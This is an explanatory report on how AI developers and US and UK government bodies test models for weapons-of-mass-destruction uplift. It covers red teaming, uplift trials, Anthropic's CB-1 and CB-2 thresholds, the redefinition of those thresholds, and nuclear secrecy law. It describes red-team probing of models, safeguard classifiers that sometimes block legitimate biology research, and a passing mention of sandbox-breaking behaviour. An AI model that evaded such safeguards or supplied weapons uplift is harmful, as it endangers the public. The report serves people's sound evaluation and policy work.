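# Why AI developers need government experts and classified knowledge to test for weapons risks

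## The problem: judging weapons risks that a company is not allowed to study fully

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release for many kinds of harm, including the risk that a model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Nuclear risks are hard for them to test because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret and employ most of the people who have it. Nuclear technology is dual-use, since the physics behind a power reactor also serves a weapons programme. In an account of its work with the US Department of Energy, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, said information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that evaluating these risks is "challenging for a private company acting alone".

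Anthropic's remark concerned nuclear weapons, whereas governments now also test models for help with chemical and biological ones. Anthropic also did not claim that a company can learn nothing by itself. How much the remark implies depends on what a developer has to find out, and on which parts of that it could not learn even by hiring better people.

### What a developer has to decide before release

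A developer has to judge whether its model gives dangerous uplift. Uplift is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with a model than with other available sources. If the uplift is or might be dangerous, the developer must also judge whether its safeguards (refusals, filters and limits on access) will keep the dangerous help from people who would misuse it.

How much uplift a model gives depends on what its help is compared with. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes uplift as help beyond what the user already knows. By that measure, a model that recites a textbook gives a novice a good deal of uplift. It adds much less to what a would-be weapon builder could already find with a search engine and a university library.

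Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two versions of the same model, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It released both versions in the autumn of 2026. Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser ones and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reached the same judgement about that model and applied the same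 biological safeguards. A finding of CB-1 capability therefore does not stop a release, but it makes the decision depend more on the safeguards.

A model with overcautious safeguards might refuse legitimate coursework in nuclear engineering, as Anthropic noted, and one with permissive safeguards might help someone with bad intentions. A common safeguard is a classifier, an AI system that labels text, here as concerning or benign. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks, and an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic recorded about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks in early testing than with the previous version and says that the safeguards are as robust as before. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos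 5.2* (2026) gives the biology and cybersecurity safeguards as the reason the company can offer the model to everyone. Whoever sets up such a classifier has to know which questions matter to a weapon builder, and for nuclear weapons that knowledge is partly secret.

The judgement about uplift is not mechanical either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise in which participants worked through scientific scenarios with Mythos 5.2. In the scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided the model had not reached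 the CB-2 threshold. The commentator agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed it.

Testing whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon requires graders who can recognise a workable plan. Few biologists can do this for a biological weapon, but a company can hire them and publish the scores they give. The people best able to grade a plan for a nuclear weapon hold security clearances, and the law may forbid them to tell an uncleared company why they gave an answer a particular score.

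### How the testing works

Much of the testing is red teaming, which Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* describes as experts testing a system by trying to break it. The experts act as misusers and try to get harmful help from a model. When testing for weapons risks, they must also judge whether the model's answer would be of any use to a real misuser.

Pre-deployment testing takes place before release, when the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back. Developers do most of it themselves. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and brought in outside evaluators for some of the rest. Help Net Security reported that three outside organisations tested the underlying model of Mythos 5.2 before its release: the UK government's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design.

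Testers often need more than one version of a model. A refusal reveals little about what the model could have answered, so testing its capabilities requires a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing the safeguards requires the version that the public will use. Anthropic chose between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on these grounds, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* confirms that developers frequently give the US government models with weakened safeguards or none. Only the developer can supply such a version, so the government depends on the company's cooperation to test an unreleased commercial model as much as the company depends on the government's knowledge.

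Developers publish much of what they learn in a system card, a report that accompanies a model and describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas in more than 200 pages. Readers can follow Anthropic's reasoning on biology in some detail, but the table of contents, which has headings for chemical and biological evaluations, has none for nuclear or radiological ones. Someone may still have run such tests, since a company may have little it can publish about the results of a secret test.

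### What a company may lack

"Government expertise" covers three different things, and a company that lacks one of them may have the others.

The first obstacle is that some of the relevant knowledge is classified, which means that a government restricts it by law to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. A company without such people cannot use this knowledge to write test questions or mark the answers. Someone who has never seen weapons design data may be unable to tell whether a fluent answer on the subject is nonsense, a restatement of an encyclopaedia or a secret. The company cannot solve this problem by spending more money, because the government must either clear the company's staff or have its own staff do the testing.

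Expertise can also be public but rare. The knowledge is available in journals and university courses, but few people have enough training and practice to apply it. One example is DualChem, the chemistry test that FedScoop described. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it in partnership with the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Experts selected its 600 questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. According to Scale, the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed the ability to build a good test. Scale has kept the questions private so that models cannot learn them in advance, but this does not make the chemistry itself secret. A company can buy much of this sort of expertise.

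Finally, a company with the right scientists may still lack the facilities or legal permission to check a model's answer by experiment. The work might require a high-containment laboratory, a licence for radioactive material or a substance that the law bars from private possession. Some universities and private laboratories have such permits, so the government is not always the only possible partner, but it decides who gets a permit.

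The four kinds of weapon differ on all this:

- **Nuclear:** all three gaps are wide, since design information is secret, few people outside state programmes have relevant experience, and governments control the materials and the specialised facilities.
- **Radiological:** these weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and because medicine and industry use such material openly, secrecy matters less than practical expertise and the licences to handle it.
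- **Biological:** most of the underlying science is in print, so the main gaps are hands-on skill, which few people have, and access to laboratories that may work with dangerous pathogens.
- **Chemical:** much of the chemistry is public and trained chemists are comparatively numerous, but knowledge of the weapons themselves is rarer, and international law bars the making of chemical weapons and leaves only narrow room for work with the agents.

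Governments also hold some secret knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, from former weapons programmes and from intelligence. But secrecy accounts for less of the difficulty of judging these risks than it does for nuclear weapons, so an argument that holds for a nuclear test may be much weaker for a chemical one.

### The government bodies involved

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and for countering nuclear threats. It began testing Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks in April 2024. The department's national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, do much of the science behind the US nuclear arsenal and have also taken part in the work with Anthropic.

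The Commerce Department has its own testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) presented that change as a transformation of the institute, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

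The centre took its present name in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Researchers normally use that term for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, but the order applies it to whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the text quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*. Older documents credit the centre's agreements and evaluations to the AI Safety Institute or to CAISI, which are earlier names for the same body.

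According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons, which are the NNSA's area, are not among the examples, though CAISSI is to coordinate with the Department of Energy and other agencies. This division of work is not strict. When the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST stated that they supported testing in classified settings and that evaluators from across government might take part. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

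The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is CAISSI's British counterpart. Its budget is roughly eight times as large, based on figures in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also tests American models, as it did with Mythos 5.2.

### The question at issue

The claim that developers need these government bodies comes largely from the developers and the bodies themselves. When the NNSA's tests of Claude became public in November 2024, Axios quoted Marina Favaro, who led national security policy at Anthropic, on the federal government's "unique expertise". Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, called her agency's expertise "uniquely situated" for such evaluations. Both organizations had something to gain from the claim. Anthropic had launched a partnership a week earlier to supply Claude to US intelligence agencies, and a public agency has reasons to present its own knowledge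 as indispensable. They may well be right, and for nuclear weapons their claim has a firm basis in law. But Anthropic did not disclose the test results, so outsiders could not compare them with what a company or university might have found without the NNSA.

This leaves two separate questions. The first is how much developers really need government expertise for each kind of weapon and each kind of gap. The second is how well government tests meet that need, since an agency may have the right knowledge and still test too little or too late, or be unable to tell the developer enough to act on.

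## What developers can test without government help

As part of its own release process, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, on biology in three ways. Experts questioned the model and judged its replies, participants in two trials worked on biology tasks, and automated tests scored the model without human graders. A few researchers have also used a fourth method, in which people carry out the work at a laboratory bench. A company can arrange any of the four without government help. The methods differ in cost, in how closely they resemble what someone misusing the model would do, and in how much the grader has to know.

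### Question sets and other automated tests

In the cheapest test, specialists write questions and an answer key, the developer gives the questions to the model, and software marks the replies. The developer can run the same questions on every new model and compare the scores. Much of this material comes from outside the company. The CB-1 tests for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, included the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical problems in virology laboratories. Anthropic credits the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, with contributing to that evaluation.

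Automated tests can also give a model a task to carry out. In one that Anthropic uses for CB-2, the model has to predict the properties of RNA sequences and then design new ones. Anthropic (2026) reports results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards. Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties better than the much more capable Mythos 5.1, but it struggled to turn its predictions into designs. Ranking the two models by prediction score alone would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

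A model's score on such a task also depends on the resources it gets. Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 noted that human participants had two to three hours for the RNA task, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes). At the public price for Fable 5.1, a million tokens cost $50, far less than several hours of a specialist's pay. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, and they asked Anthropic to raise the model's budget or publish how its score changes with the budget. If the score is still rising at a million tokens, the published result understates what a malicious user with more money could achieve.

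Anthropic relies on automated tests alone for some weaker models. It tested Haiku 5.5 without human experts or participants because the model is not among the most capable. On four tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 roughly matched or outscored Claude Sonnet 5 but scored lower than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic treats it as having CB-1 capabilities and applies filters accordingly.

Automated tests measure what the model can do by itself, but not whether an untrained person would ask it the right questions, notice a wrong answer or manage to carry out a correct instruction. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) notes that leading models outperform experts on standard tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. Before that study, few researchers had examined whether this makes the models' users any better in a laboratory.

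### Expert red teams

Expert red teams question a model in long, open-ended conversations. A company can hire the experts directly or through a contractor. The experts use their own judgement rather than an answer key to assess the model's responses, so the test can reveal faults and strengths that no question writer foresaw.

Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 rests mostly on this kind of evidence. Red teaming with experts and non-experts revealed weaknesses, most of which a multiple-choice test would have missed. The model showed poor strategic judgement, did not produce expert-level ideas and gave technical guidance with the wrong degree of confidence.

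The method's weakness is that it relies on few experts. According to the outside reviewers, some of these evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on how much the model would help with chemical weapons and whether its plans were feasible. With three raters, one person's opinion can change the result. The reviewers also expected the method to become harder to use, because expert grading takes time and developers are releasing new models more and more quickly. They wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts and develop new automated tests for CB-2. Anthropic had introduced no new automated CB-2 tests since May 2026.

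### Trials with human participants

In a standard uplift trial, organisers randomly assign participants to a group that may use the model or a group that has only other sources, such as the internet. Both groups get the same task, and graders score their work. Anthropic ran two uplift trials on Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols (written instructions for laboratory work) and one on a catastrophic biology scenario.

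Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 included scenarios on rare earths and bacteriophages. Both appear to be harmless stand-ins that would let Anthropic test scientific planning without asking anyone to plan a weapon. Of the 16 participants in the rare-earth scenario, 14 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, about the same share as for bacteriophages. In the results that thezvi quotes, the highest-rated report came from a team of phage experts. A single report is weak evidence, but it fits Anthropic's view that the model adds to expertise more than it replaces it.

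Anthropic found the model highly capable at literature review and computational analysis, but bad at judging how new an idea was and which technical details mattered. It cited papers only loosely related to the problem and overstated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so better software might raise the scores even if the model stayed the same.

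The figures on time saved are less certain than they look because they rest on what participants and graders believed would have happened without Mythos 5.2. There was no comparison group to show this directly. Thezvi doubted that the method would give advance warning of a model that did cross the CB-2 threshold. The exercise also ended with a written report, and nobody tested in a laboratory whether the graders were right about feasibility.

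### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices to carry out a series of laboratory tasks in synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological material) with both peaceful and harmful uses. They randomly assigned some participants access to AI models from mid-2025 and the rest only the internet. The researchers registered the design in advance, fixed their statistical plan before they learned who had been in which group, and had independent judges decide who had succeeded. Most earlier studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time.

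Four of the participants with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 per cent). In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, the researchers estimated that access to a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The interval around this estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

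The trial is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices competent at this work, because about 95 per cent of the people who had them failed to complete the sequence. It is weak evidence on whether the models helped a little, because so few people in either group succeeded that the researchers could have missed a real difference. It also provides no direct evidence about later models, and developers had already released several by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Anthropic's decision to treat its 2026 models as having CB-1 capabilities is consistent with the trial, since those models are newer and CB-1 concerns people with some scientific training.

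Hong and colleagues ran their trial without classified knowledge, using a laboratory, suitable tasks, competent judges and enough time, all of which a company can pay for. For much of biology, money, speed and the number of participants therefore limit the evidence more than secrecy does. Testing the later steps towards a weapon would involve dangerous agents, so permits become the obstacle. A government laboratory could test more of those steps, but its trial would be just as slow and its results might be just as out of date.

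### How Anthropic decides on CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has to use this mixture of scores, ratings and reports to decide whether a model has crossed each threshold. The CB-1 threshold concerns known weapons. Its definition refers to a "basic technical background", and *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. The model's help must extend to deploying the weapon, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. According to the notes, Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold in April 2026, because it gave specific information that could save even experts a lot of time.

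Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, during 2026. The older version covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The current version covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, adds that the substitute must match world-leading specialists throughout a weapon's development. ConductAtlas found the change in the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, so the new wording was in place when Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June.

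In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These findings are consistent only because the threshold now depends on whether a model can substitute for specialists. A well-resourced team already employs specialists, and a model may greatly speed up their work without being able to replace them. But the more of a specialist's work the model can do, the harder it is to tell whether it could replace the specialist or only help.

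Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold under the older wording, but that version gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example, whereas Anthropic's finding was about well-resourced ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists the threshold among the changes to its policy. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic regards the revision as a clarification, while Thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sees it as a narrowing. He accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about a threshold that covers no other. His concern seems justified, since a model that made an existing team of experts several times faster would also be dangerous. Because Anthropic writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides on the result, a change in the wording can matter as much as a change in the scores.

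Anthropic has since reached the same verdict on every model in the table, often by comparison with an earlier one.

| Model | Date (2026) | Anthropic's reasoning on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | Below the threshold, but a much less clear judgement than before |
| Opus 5 | July | Poses no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Below the threshold, "with some uncertainty" |
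| Opus 5.5 | September | Differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shares several of its disqualifying weaknesses |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September | Less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests |
| Haiku 5.5 | October | Well below models that do not meet the threshold |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Stronger results from participants, but persistent failures of judgement |

Comparing models saves a lot of work, but it makes the conclusions about Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and the smaller models depend on a few judgements about the Mythos models, and those judgements depend on a small number of experts. If Anthropic were wrong about Mythos 5.1, it would probably be wrong about Opus 5.5 too.

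The estimates affect which safeguards a model gets, even when it falls below the threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 broad safeguards that also restrict biology research with both good and harmful uses. It judged Sonnet 5.5 much less able than Opus 5.5 to help with novel weapons and released it with the narrower safeguards of Opus 5.

The outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. Their main objection was that nobody outside Anthropic had checked. For other risks, such as a model acting on its own, the company had let outside organisations examine a near-final version, but it disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological risks. The reviewers found this "highly concerning" because so much of the evidence was a matter of opinion and Anthropic was less sure than before. They proposed that an independent assessor see all the unpublished data and publish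 a conclusion, as SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic had three outside organisations test Mythos 5.2 before its release, but this meets the objection only if at least one of them examined the model's biological capabilities.

Their proposal would work for biology without government involvement, because an assessor with the right training could read the transcripts, disagree with the graders and explain why in public.

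### Nuclear and radiological questions

OpenAI (2024), the company behind ChatGPT, used some of the same methods to test its o1 model for nuclear and radiological weapons risks. It described the tests in the model's system card, published in December 2024. Experts held free-form conversations with the model to find out whether it could help with steps in developing a weapon. OpenAI also used two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set tested general knowledge of nuclear engineering with 222 questions that emphasized non-proliferation (preventing the spread of nuclear weapons).

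The other set was harder, with 87 questions that required calculations, connections between fields and tacit knowledge, the know-how that specialists seldom write down. Topics included radiation exposure, sabotage, theft of radioactive material and weapons development. OpenAI's o1 model answered 70 per cent correctly, well above the older GPT-4o. It scored about the same before and after OpenAI applied its safeguards, so the set measured the model's knowledge, not whether it would refuse to help someone who intended harm.

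One academic, Jake Hecla, wrote both sets. OpenAI describes him as a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a doctorate in nuclear engineering. A company can therefore buy a serious test of publicly available nuclear knowledge from one well-qualified person. Such a test probably covers more of the problem for radiological weapons, where less is secret, than for nuclear ones.

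Based on the unclassified information it had, OpenAI believed that o1 with its safeguards could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. Although it had experts, questions and scores to draw on, it said the assessment was "limited by what we can test" and that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the US Department of Energy.

Companies' published summaries do not always report nuclear risk separately. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, which covers a model from early 2025, gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks a single combined rating of "Medium" before safeguards, so a reader cannot tell how much of that rating, if any, comes from nuclear weapons. Anthropic's summaries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 give no nuclear or radiological results.

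More questions, more experts and longer conversations would improve OpenAI's tests, but a company can score answers only against knowledge it may lawfully hold. A high score on an unclassified question set shows that a model knows the open literature, which a determined person could read anyway. Because the set may leave out the steps a weapon depends on, even a low score is not fully reassuring. In open conversation, a model might combine published facts into a detailed design suggestion that appears in no textbook, and an expert without access to classified material could check it only against physics and the published record.

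## What government knowledge adds to a test

A government specialist with a security clearance can check a model's answer against records that outside experts lack, from a state that has designed, built and exploded nuclear weapons. US law restricts who may read those records. Most secrecy laws cover only the government's own information, but this one covers information about nuclear weapons no matter who produces it.

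### Restricted Data

Congress created the legal category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it when it rewrote the Act in 1954. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. Data leave the category only when the government declassifies or removes them. It has done so for most of the data needed for civilian nuclear power stations, so universities can teach reactor engineering openly.

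Under the Atomic Energy Act, information on three subjects, including nuclear weapons design, is secret unless an official has decided otherwise, so lawyers call it "born secret". Most other US information becomes secret only if an official decides it should be, and the official may do so only if the government owns, produced or controls it. According to *AI "Born Secret"?*, an article from Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP, the doctrine applies even to someone who works out weapons design information without access to classified sources.

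This secrecy also tends to last longer. The Department of Energy's guide for officials who review files, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), says that ordinary national security documents are declassified automatically on a set date or event, with some exemptions. Documents containing Restricted Data are never declassified automatically, and only the department's own reviewers can declassify them. Some data on the military use of weapons have moved into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. The law, as published in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), allows such a move only if the energy and defence authorities agree that the data mainly concern military use and that they can safeguard them adequately.

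Outside the Defense Department, a person needs a Q clearance from the Department of Energy to see Restricted Data at the Secret or Top Secret level, and an L clearance to see it at the Confidential level. A Q clearance requires a full background investigation. In the early years, the armed forces found this process too slow for people who changed posts often, which is partly why Congress created the Formerly Restricted category in 1954. The wait would be at least as much of a problem for an AI company that releases a new model every month or two.

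A company without cleared staff has no lawful access to the correct answers. It may not be able to write the best questions either, since a precise question about a difficulty reveals that the difficulty exists. It also can't get an informal opinion from a weapons scientist. Under the "no comment" policy in federal regulations (eCFR), people with access to nuclear secrets must not confirm or deny that something in public circulation is accurate or secret.

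The company can at least learn which subjects are sensitive, because the department's guide is public and much of it lists words, places and names that may signal nuclear secrets. But the department warns that the guide will not help readers determine what is classified. An official who finds such a term in context should send the document to a trained reviewer. A developer could use the list to spot conversations about weapons, but not to tell which of them contained anything true.

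### Could a model's answer be Restricted Data?

If a person can create Restricted Data by working out a problem, a model may be able to as well, because the legal definition depends on what the data concern, not on who produced them. No court has decided this. The nearest case dates from 1979, when Howard Morland, an activist with no clearance, used public sources to write an article for the US magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works.

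The Department of Energy sued to stop publication. According to Princeton CITP, the government accepted that the science was in the public domain but saw a danger in "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article. No higher court ruled on whether the "born secret" doctrine is constitutional. Princeton CITP sees the case as an example of how courts might apply the Act to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

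The Federation of American Scientists, a US group that has long followed government secrecy, distinguishes disputes like Morland's, which concerned information the government had already produced and classified, from those over new inventions. A chatbot that pieced together a known secret from public fragments would present a case much like Morland's. There is less precedent for a chatbot devising something no weapons laboratory had thought of, although in 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of a uranium enrichment process that Silex, a private Australian company, had developed.

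Free speech law, however, makes it harder for the US government to restrict AI output and research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the government might restrict dangerous AI work, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a language model's text when a person uses the model as a tool. It also calls classifying AI research a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which US courts rarely allow. Morland's publisher made a similar objection, but the judge still granted the injunction.

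A developer is unlikely to face prosecution because its model happened to produce secret information. The Act's criminal penalties for disclosure apply to people who intend to harm the United States or have reason to believe the data will be used to harm it. The developer's legal position might be weaker after a government tester told it what the model could produce.

The legal uncertainty creates a practical problem long before any court case. A company's own red team might draw Restricted Data out of a model without recognising it, store the transcript on an ordinary server and quote from it in a system card. Someone with a clearance has to read the transcript to determine whether it contains Restricted Data, so developers have a reason to involve the government even if its specialists turn out to be no better than outsiders at measuring uplift.

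### An uncleared expert and a cleared one

Suppose a tester asks a model how to solve a particular problem in making a nuclear weapon, and the model fluently describes a method. A physicist without a clearance marks the method as plausible because it obeys the laws of physics and agrees with the published histories. A weapons designer with a Q clearance may know whether it works, because her laboratory has tried it or something similar.

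The physicist's verdict may be a false alarm. A method can be sound at every step by textbook standards and still fail for a reason found only in classified files. The developer would then think its model is more dangerous than it is, and might hold back a release unnecessarily.

The physicist may also miss a real danger. If the published histories are wrong on some point, a correct answer that contradicts them looks like a mistake. Or the answer may include a detail that the physicist would mistake for public knowledge but that would save a weapons programme a year of failed attempts.

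In a hypothetical test, the model gives 100 answers, 10 of which would help a weapon builder. The physicist flags 6 of those 10 but also flags 18 of the 90 useless ones. The developer gets a list of 24 answers, more than twice the number that are dangerous. Three-quarters of the list is harmless, and 4 dangerous answers are missing from it. The developer could correct for this if it knew how often the physicist made each kind of mistake, but measuring that requires already knowing which answers are dangerous.

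Outside experts can still catch gross errors. *AI Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, describes how Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for weapon designs. Both gave him garbled ones, although Gemini came much closer to reality on one historical bomb. Wellerstein could tell this from the historical record. As models improve, though, the remaining errors will be ones that can't be found using the public record, so outside experts will become less useful for grading answers as accurate grading becomes more important.

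A cleared weapons designer can also misjudge a risk. States want weapons that are reliable, safe to store and small enough to deliver, so someone who has spent a career on those requirements might dismiss a crude method that a terrorist group would accept. The Department of Energy's guide lists improvised nuclear devices among its sensitive subjects, so the government has at least considered the problem.

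### Five things a government tester can add

Most obviously, government knowledge gives testers correct answers. With a classified answer key, they can ask about what the open literature leaves out or gets wrong, which OpenAI could not do when it tested o1. The key is much less useful in biology, where a laboratory can often settle a dispute by experiment and publish the result.

Knowing which step matters may be even more useful than having the answer key. Tests usually weight every question equally, but a weapons project fails if any essential step fails. In a project with five independent steps, a team might have a 90 per cent chance of managing each of the first four and a 5 per cent chance of managing the last. Its chance of finishing would be 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3 per cent. A model that made the four easy steps certain would raise this to only 5 per cent. A model that helped only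 with the hard step, lifting the team's chance there to 50 per cent, would raise it to about 33 per cent. The first model, which is far less dangerous, would score higher on a test with one question per step.

People who have run a weapons programme, or have watched foreign programmes fail, are well placed to know which step is hardest, but they are not the only source of this knowledge. Researchers have written at length about how Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, struggled to make chemical and biological weapons. Trials with novices can also show where people get stuck, at least on harmless versions of the work. For nuclear weapons, there is no comparable public record of a group's attempt, and nobody can run a realistic trial.

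Governments also collect intelligence on the people who might misuse a model. An intelligence agency may know which groups want a weapon, what training their members have and what they have already tried. A developer sees what its users ask, which an agency may not, but seldom knows who those users are. This intelligence is probably more useful for chemical, biological and radiological weapons than for nuclear weapons, which fewer groups could obtain.

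Intelligence is also the hardest government contribution for outsiders to check, and agencies have made serious mistakes about weapons. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US and British intelligence wrongly concluded that the country had chemical and biological weapons. If a tester tells a developer that a group lacks a certain skill, the developer cannot judge how good the evidence is.

Government experts can add a fourth thing, judgement about when public facts become sensitive in combination, which is relevant to the government's argument against *The Progressive*. Chatbots routinely combine facts from many sources. For nuclear weapons, only someone who knows the secret can tell when a collection of published facts amounts to it. Biologists can debate the same question openly, using the papers themselves. Officials may lean towards caution because they are more likely to get into trouble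 for a leak than for keeping too much secret. A developer that accepted their judgement without question might block a lot of harmless physics.

Finally, a government has the authority and facilities to test an AI model's answers as well as read them. The United States set off more than a thousand nuclear explosions up to 1992, and its weapons laboratories use the records to check their computer simulations. A weapons designer who doubts a model's suggestion could in principle test it in one of these simulations. A government laboratory can also experiment with plutonium, dangerous pathogens or chemical agents, though the developer would have to wait for the results.

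The value of each addition depends on the weapon. The table's ratings are rough judgements based on how much of the knowledge is public and who may lawfully do the work.

| Addition | Nuclear | Radiological | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Large: the law keeps many of them secret | Small: medicine and industry use most of the science openly | Small for general chemistry, larger for the weapons themselves | Small: most of the science is in print |
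| Knowing which step matters | Large: the experience is almost all in state programmes | Moderate: licensed users know the handling problems | Moderate: past attacks have left a public record | Moderate: trials with novices reveal part of it |
| Intelligence on hostile groups | Moderate: few groups could make a serious attempt | Large | Large | Large |
| Judgement on combined facts | Large, with legal force | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate: independent scientists can judge much of it |
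| Authority and facilities | Large: no private substitute | Moderate: hospitals and companies hold licences | Large: a treaty leaves few lawful sites | Moderate: some universities have suitable laboratories |

Only the nuclear column is large almost all the way down. In the other three, the strongest entries concern hostile groups and legal permission.

### How far outsiders have got without secrets

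The best evidence against the value of nuclear secrecy is the Nth Country Experiment. The US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran it between 1964 and 1967 to find out whether a country with no access to nuclear secrets could design a bomb. The laboratory gave the task to three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. They usually worked two at a time and could use only unclassified literature.

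The physicists needed about three person-years, spread over two and a half years. They chose the harder of the two basic types of bomb, and the laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible. They worked in the 1960s, with the libraries and computers of the time. A physicist today starts with far more published material, even without a chatbot.

The experiment shows that secrecy did not stop competent physicists from producing a design. It is weaker evidence about terrorists or amateurs, since all the participants had doctorates and were paid to work at a well-equipped laboratory. They could also describe an experiment and have specialists at Livermore work out the result, which is help that few such groups could count on. A model that could reliably work out such results would considerably help a team that already knew the physics.

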